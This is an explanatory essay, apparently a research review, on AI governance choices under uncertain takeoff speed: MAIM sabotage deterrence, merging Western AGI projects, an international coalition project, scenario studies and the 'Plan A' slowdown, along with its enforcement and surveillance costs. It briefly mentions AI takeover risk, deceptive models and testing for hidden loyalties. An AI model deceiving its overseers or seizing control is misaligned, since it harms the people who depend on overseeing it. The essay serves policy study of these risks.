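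Deterrence works only if states can see how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than its proponents admit. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the objection, because METR could measure the acceleration only roughly even with the company's cooperation. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they could miss a software intelligence explosion because it wouldn't need one.

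States would also have to know when to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research where AI only assists. But AI is taking over research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a project becomes fully autonomous. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A state that strikes early risks hitting ordinary research, but if a project's capability is doubling every month, waiting a few months could let it get far ahead.

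MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop progress. A ruined training run wastes time and money, but the researchers still know how to start another. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff would be stable only if each side could monitor and sabotage the other's projects well enough, though states could improve both abilities. Deterrence gets harder as AI spreads, because the threat of sabotage has to cover every project that might cross the line.

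The remaining danger is escalation. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that states may not know who attacked them or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training goes wrong anyway, because this hides covert sabotage. But a threat deters poorly if the victim never learns it was carried out, and a state could mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. The paper notes that an open race would also raise the risk of escalation, so this danger is not a reason to race.

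Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That is a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but it doesn't show that those attempts would produce a stable peace. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the standoff, which they don't intend to last for decades, to agree on ways of checking one another's projects. This will be much easier if AI doesn't improve faster than the inspectors can work.

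## One project or many: how takeoff speed enters the choice

Governments can influence the number of AI projects before any one pulls ahead. The United States, for instance, could merge its leading AI companies into one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine that option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), comparing how one project and several would affect racing, concentration of power and information security. All three comparisons depend on whether the takeoff lasts months or a decade.

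### Racing

A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so it should have less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research and build safer products, at least if customers can tell which products are safer.

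Events since 2024 make competition on safety look less reliable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that his company tried to get AI developers to compete on safety. He now thinks they also have to slow down so work on the risks can keep up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask for tools to pace the whole industry, which might relieve that pressure without a merger.

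The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips should lengthen the American lead, which would let the United States go slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when caution matters most. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, a later pause would be harder to defend, even with a longer lead.

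Suppose a merger sets American developers back four months while they combine their staff and data centres, then makes them 25% faster. They need 16 months to make up the lost time. If the takeoff is over within a year of the merger, they finish with a shorter lead than they would have had without it. Over ten years they gain about 26 months if China doesn't respond, though it would have plenty of time to do so.

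### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would make a coup easier. It would remove the companies best able to notice and expose a project's misconduct. It would also remove the pressure to sell good AI widely and cheaply, so the rest of the world would have less of it. The merged project would probably be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

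The government could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or banning the project from lobbying and from investing in the media. But separate companies sell their best models because they would otherwise lose customers, whereas a single project would do so only while the policy lasted.

A ten-year takeoff would include at least two presidential elections, so voters and Congress would have chances to fix a badly designed project. But the project would also have years to make everyone dependent on it. A six-month takeoff could begin and end under one president, and any mistake in the project's rules would probably still be there at the end.

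Takeoff speed also affects how concentrated power would be without a merger. If a fast takeoff would let one company get far ahead of the others anyway, merging the companies adds less concentration than it would in a close race.

### Security against theft

One project has fewer security systems to defend than several, and more money and government help to defend them. But thieves would try harder to rob it, and start earlier. They can also get in through staff and buildings, so a project larger than all the separate companies combined could be easier to steal from.

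Suppose that three companies each have an independent 20% chance of having their best model stolen during a takeoff. The chance that at least one of them is robbed is 49%. A single project would face a lower risk, 40%, even if thieves were twice as likely to succeed against it as against any one company, but a successful theft would give them the combined work of all three.

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to keep AI from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to persist. They also think the US government could provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. This is more plausible in a slow takeoff, in which companies would have years to vet staff, rebuild data centres and learn from break-ins at other companies. In a fast takeoff, they would have to rely mostly on the security they had at the start.

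### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

They list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could afford good enough security. Regulation might fail to restrain racing between companies. China might lack the chips to speed up in response to a merger. They hadn't seen a convincing plan for a central project with safeguards that last, but someone might design one.

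The choice depends most on how much weight each danger gets. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Suppose that a merger cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the merger removes only two points and does more harm than good. If that chance is 50%, the merger removes ten points and is worth it. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the takeover risk significantly, though, because it would probably intensify the race with China.

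Hadshar and Davidson find a single project plausible but not inevitable. Others argue that it is inevitable, so governments should design a good one early. The rising cost of training favours fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also be closely involved through contracts, as they are with defence companies.

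They say less about whether a government could carry out a merger in time. It would need legal authority, an agreement on who owns what, and a way to combine staff and chips. If that takes 18 months and the takeoff lasts six, a government that waits for clear signs of takeoff will be too late. To have one project ready, it has to merge the companies before it knows how fast the takeoff will be. If the takeoff then lasts ten years, the government will have created a monopoly that may be very hard to undo. A government that waits and then panics might seize the leading company without any safeguards.

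### A project run by a coalition

Alternatively, several countries could share one project. Forethought's earlier case for a coalition of democracies left open how the coalition would work, but *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. Members would need the project's permission for any training run of more than 10^27 operations.

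The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need partners to pass one. With the other founders' 15%, it would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the two-thirds requirement.

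The project would have at least a temporary monopoly, so it could pause for a few months without losing a race. Half its data centres would be outside the United States, every founder could shut them down, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits if they behaved well, which should reduce their motive to steal the models or build their own.

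How well these checks work depends on the speed of the takeoff. The Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply the equipment for making new chips. That threat is serious over ten years, but much weaker during a six-month software explosion that runs on existing chips. The shutdown switches and divided weights would still work at that speed if the founders had set them up beforehand, but the author concedes that the United States might not accept the switches.

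Political support may also arrive only when there is little time left to negotiate. The author expects American leaders to accept much larger sacrifices if they believe an intelligence explosion is possible, but thinks they probably won't believe it.

The author tentatively favours the project but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions, concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be. These doubts have grown since the first draft, because the author now thinks it more likely that a software explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If so, well-regulated companies look better by comparison. The November 2026 forecasts moved towards a faster takeoff, which weakens the case for expecting a muted explosion but doesn't affect the point about commercial incentives.

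### Four combinations with two endings each

Speed and concentration can combine in any way. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows this with scenarios that vary whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. In the fast scenarios, AI research by AI rapidly produces general-purpose agents, while in the gradual ones progress levels off at narrower systems. A gradual scenario therefore isn't a slow takeoff, because AI never gets far beyond human level in it.

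Each scenario has two endings. Four of the five scenarios fit the combinations fairly well.

| Combination | Scenario | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, decentralised | Plateau | Cheap AI spreads and people have time to adapt | Criminals use an open-weight model for mass hacking |
| Gradual, centralised | Big AI | A European company offers a real alternative to the American ones | Five American companies divide the market and threaten to leave Europe |
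| Fast, centralised | Diplomacy | Researchers learn to detect deception, and a treaty licenses a few companies | Alignment research lags and an American–Chinese agreement starts to fray |
| Fast, decentralised | Arms race | Rival blocs settle into a fragile balance | The United States and China fight over Taiwan |

Diplomacy fits least well, because several companies still build AI. But governments jointly decide how capable the public models may be, which is a form of concentrated control.

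Whether a scenario reaches its better or worse ending often depends on something other than takeoff speed or the number of developers. In Diplomacy, it depends mainly on whether researchers solve alignment, and in Arms race, on whether a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war. In Big AI, however, it depends largely on concentration, since customers can switch to another provider in the better ending.

Arms race also illustrates how long a merger could take. In it, the American president acts in secret and faces no lawsuits, yet the joint project still needs about a year to reach full capacity. A takeoff lasting a few months would end before the project reached that point.

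The scenarios show that each combination is coherent, but CFG deliberately assigned them no probabilities. It also left out the case where nobody misuses powerful open-weight models, because misuse matters more for policy, not because that case is unlikely. The scenarios' details date from April 2025, and Plateau, in which agents keep losing track of long tasks, already looks wrong on that point. Even a very fast takeoff need not have a single developer. After Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models, CFG gave its fifth scenario, Takeoff, a new ending with developers spread more widely around the world.

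### Choosing the speed

Governments have had to guess how fast takeoff will be, but they could also try to control its speed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by September 2026 both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted AI development to slow down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that countries halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe AI. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

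The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A* by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects to happen. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. The countries also trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training AI below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment until it is safe to go further.

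This is slow only by comparison, since in some years the economy would more than double. The contributor gives several reasons not to go slower. Arms control agreements often collapse, as New START did after Russia invaded Ukraine. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach an intelligence explosion after just over a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on equipment that inspectors couldn't find.

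### A pause that could make the takeoff faster

Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this could make a later intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement failed. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast.

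| When the agreement fails | Extra computing power | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start a takeoff. So a policy that delays takeoff and spreads AI more widely could let whoever cheats first take control within days.

Plan A tries to prevent cheating through mutual vulnerability, somewhat like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States puts most of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China puts most of its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need a continuing signal from the other to keep working.

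According to the essay, neither country is likely to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy the American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. Each country would then be left with only the chips it had in storage, and China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild. A country that took a few days to decide might act too late.

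The essay leans towards the opposite policy of adding no more chips and letting software improve slowly. This has drawbacks, because better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. But governments can add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become the basis of the economy. With so much still unknown about enforcement, that is a good argument for starting with the policy that is easier to reverse.

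### What enforcement does to control

A slowdown can spread the ability to build AI while concentrating the power to forbid it. Plan A calls for more companies in more countries to have leading models, and for everyone to see how developers train them. But it would also ban advanced open-weight models and give governments physical access to the data centres that run nearly all AI.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would let governments watch almost everything people do with AI. The plan protects some users by not storing their conversations, but full protection covers at most 100,000 chips and partial protection at most 100 million. Up to 100 billion chips would have none. If all three limits were reached, about 99.9% of computing power would be unprotected. The critic also finds no way in the plan for governments to settle disagreements, except by bargaining and threats.

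One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with more privacy and without the ban on open weights, and that surveillance would be worse under all but one of the alternatives. That may be true, but another commenter identified a deeper problem, which is that whoever enforces a plan to spread power could drop the parts that spread it and enforce the rest. Those parts would survive only if the United States and China both wanted to keep them.

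The same dispute came up at a conference in November 2026. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, answered that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Whether Hodak is right depends largely on how long the pause lasts. At first, inspectors could concentrate on a few very large data centres. But if training methods kept improving 2.5-fold a year, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take only about 10^23 after ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch far more computers or restrict research into better methods. A pause of a year or two could be much less intrusive.

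### Measures that make sense at either speed

If nobody knows how fast a takeoff will be, the safest measures are those that would already be working when a fast one began and would do little harm in a slow one. Testing models for hidden loyalties and improving security both qualify, and Hadshar and Davidson recommend them whether there is one project or several.

They also suggest making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This rule adjusts to the speed of progress because it limits the gap in capability rather than in time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, rivals are at most about a year behind. If it grows a thousandfold a year, they are at most four months behind, though regulators would have to enforce the rule just as quickly. The rule would also make dangerous models available to more companies, so all of them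 would need good security.

Plan A and its critic both support limiting the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release. This would make a secret lead harder to build at any takeoff speed.

Tools for checking what happens inside data centres are useful even to people who oppose a pause now, because without them governments can't agree to one later. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to develop. If takeoff lasted only months, development that began once the danger was obvious would finish too late.

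The same applies to treaties and to the rules of any future project. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. Drafting these treaties and rules early doesn't commit anyone to a merger, and it would give a government forced to act within weeks a better option than emergency powers.
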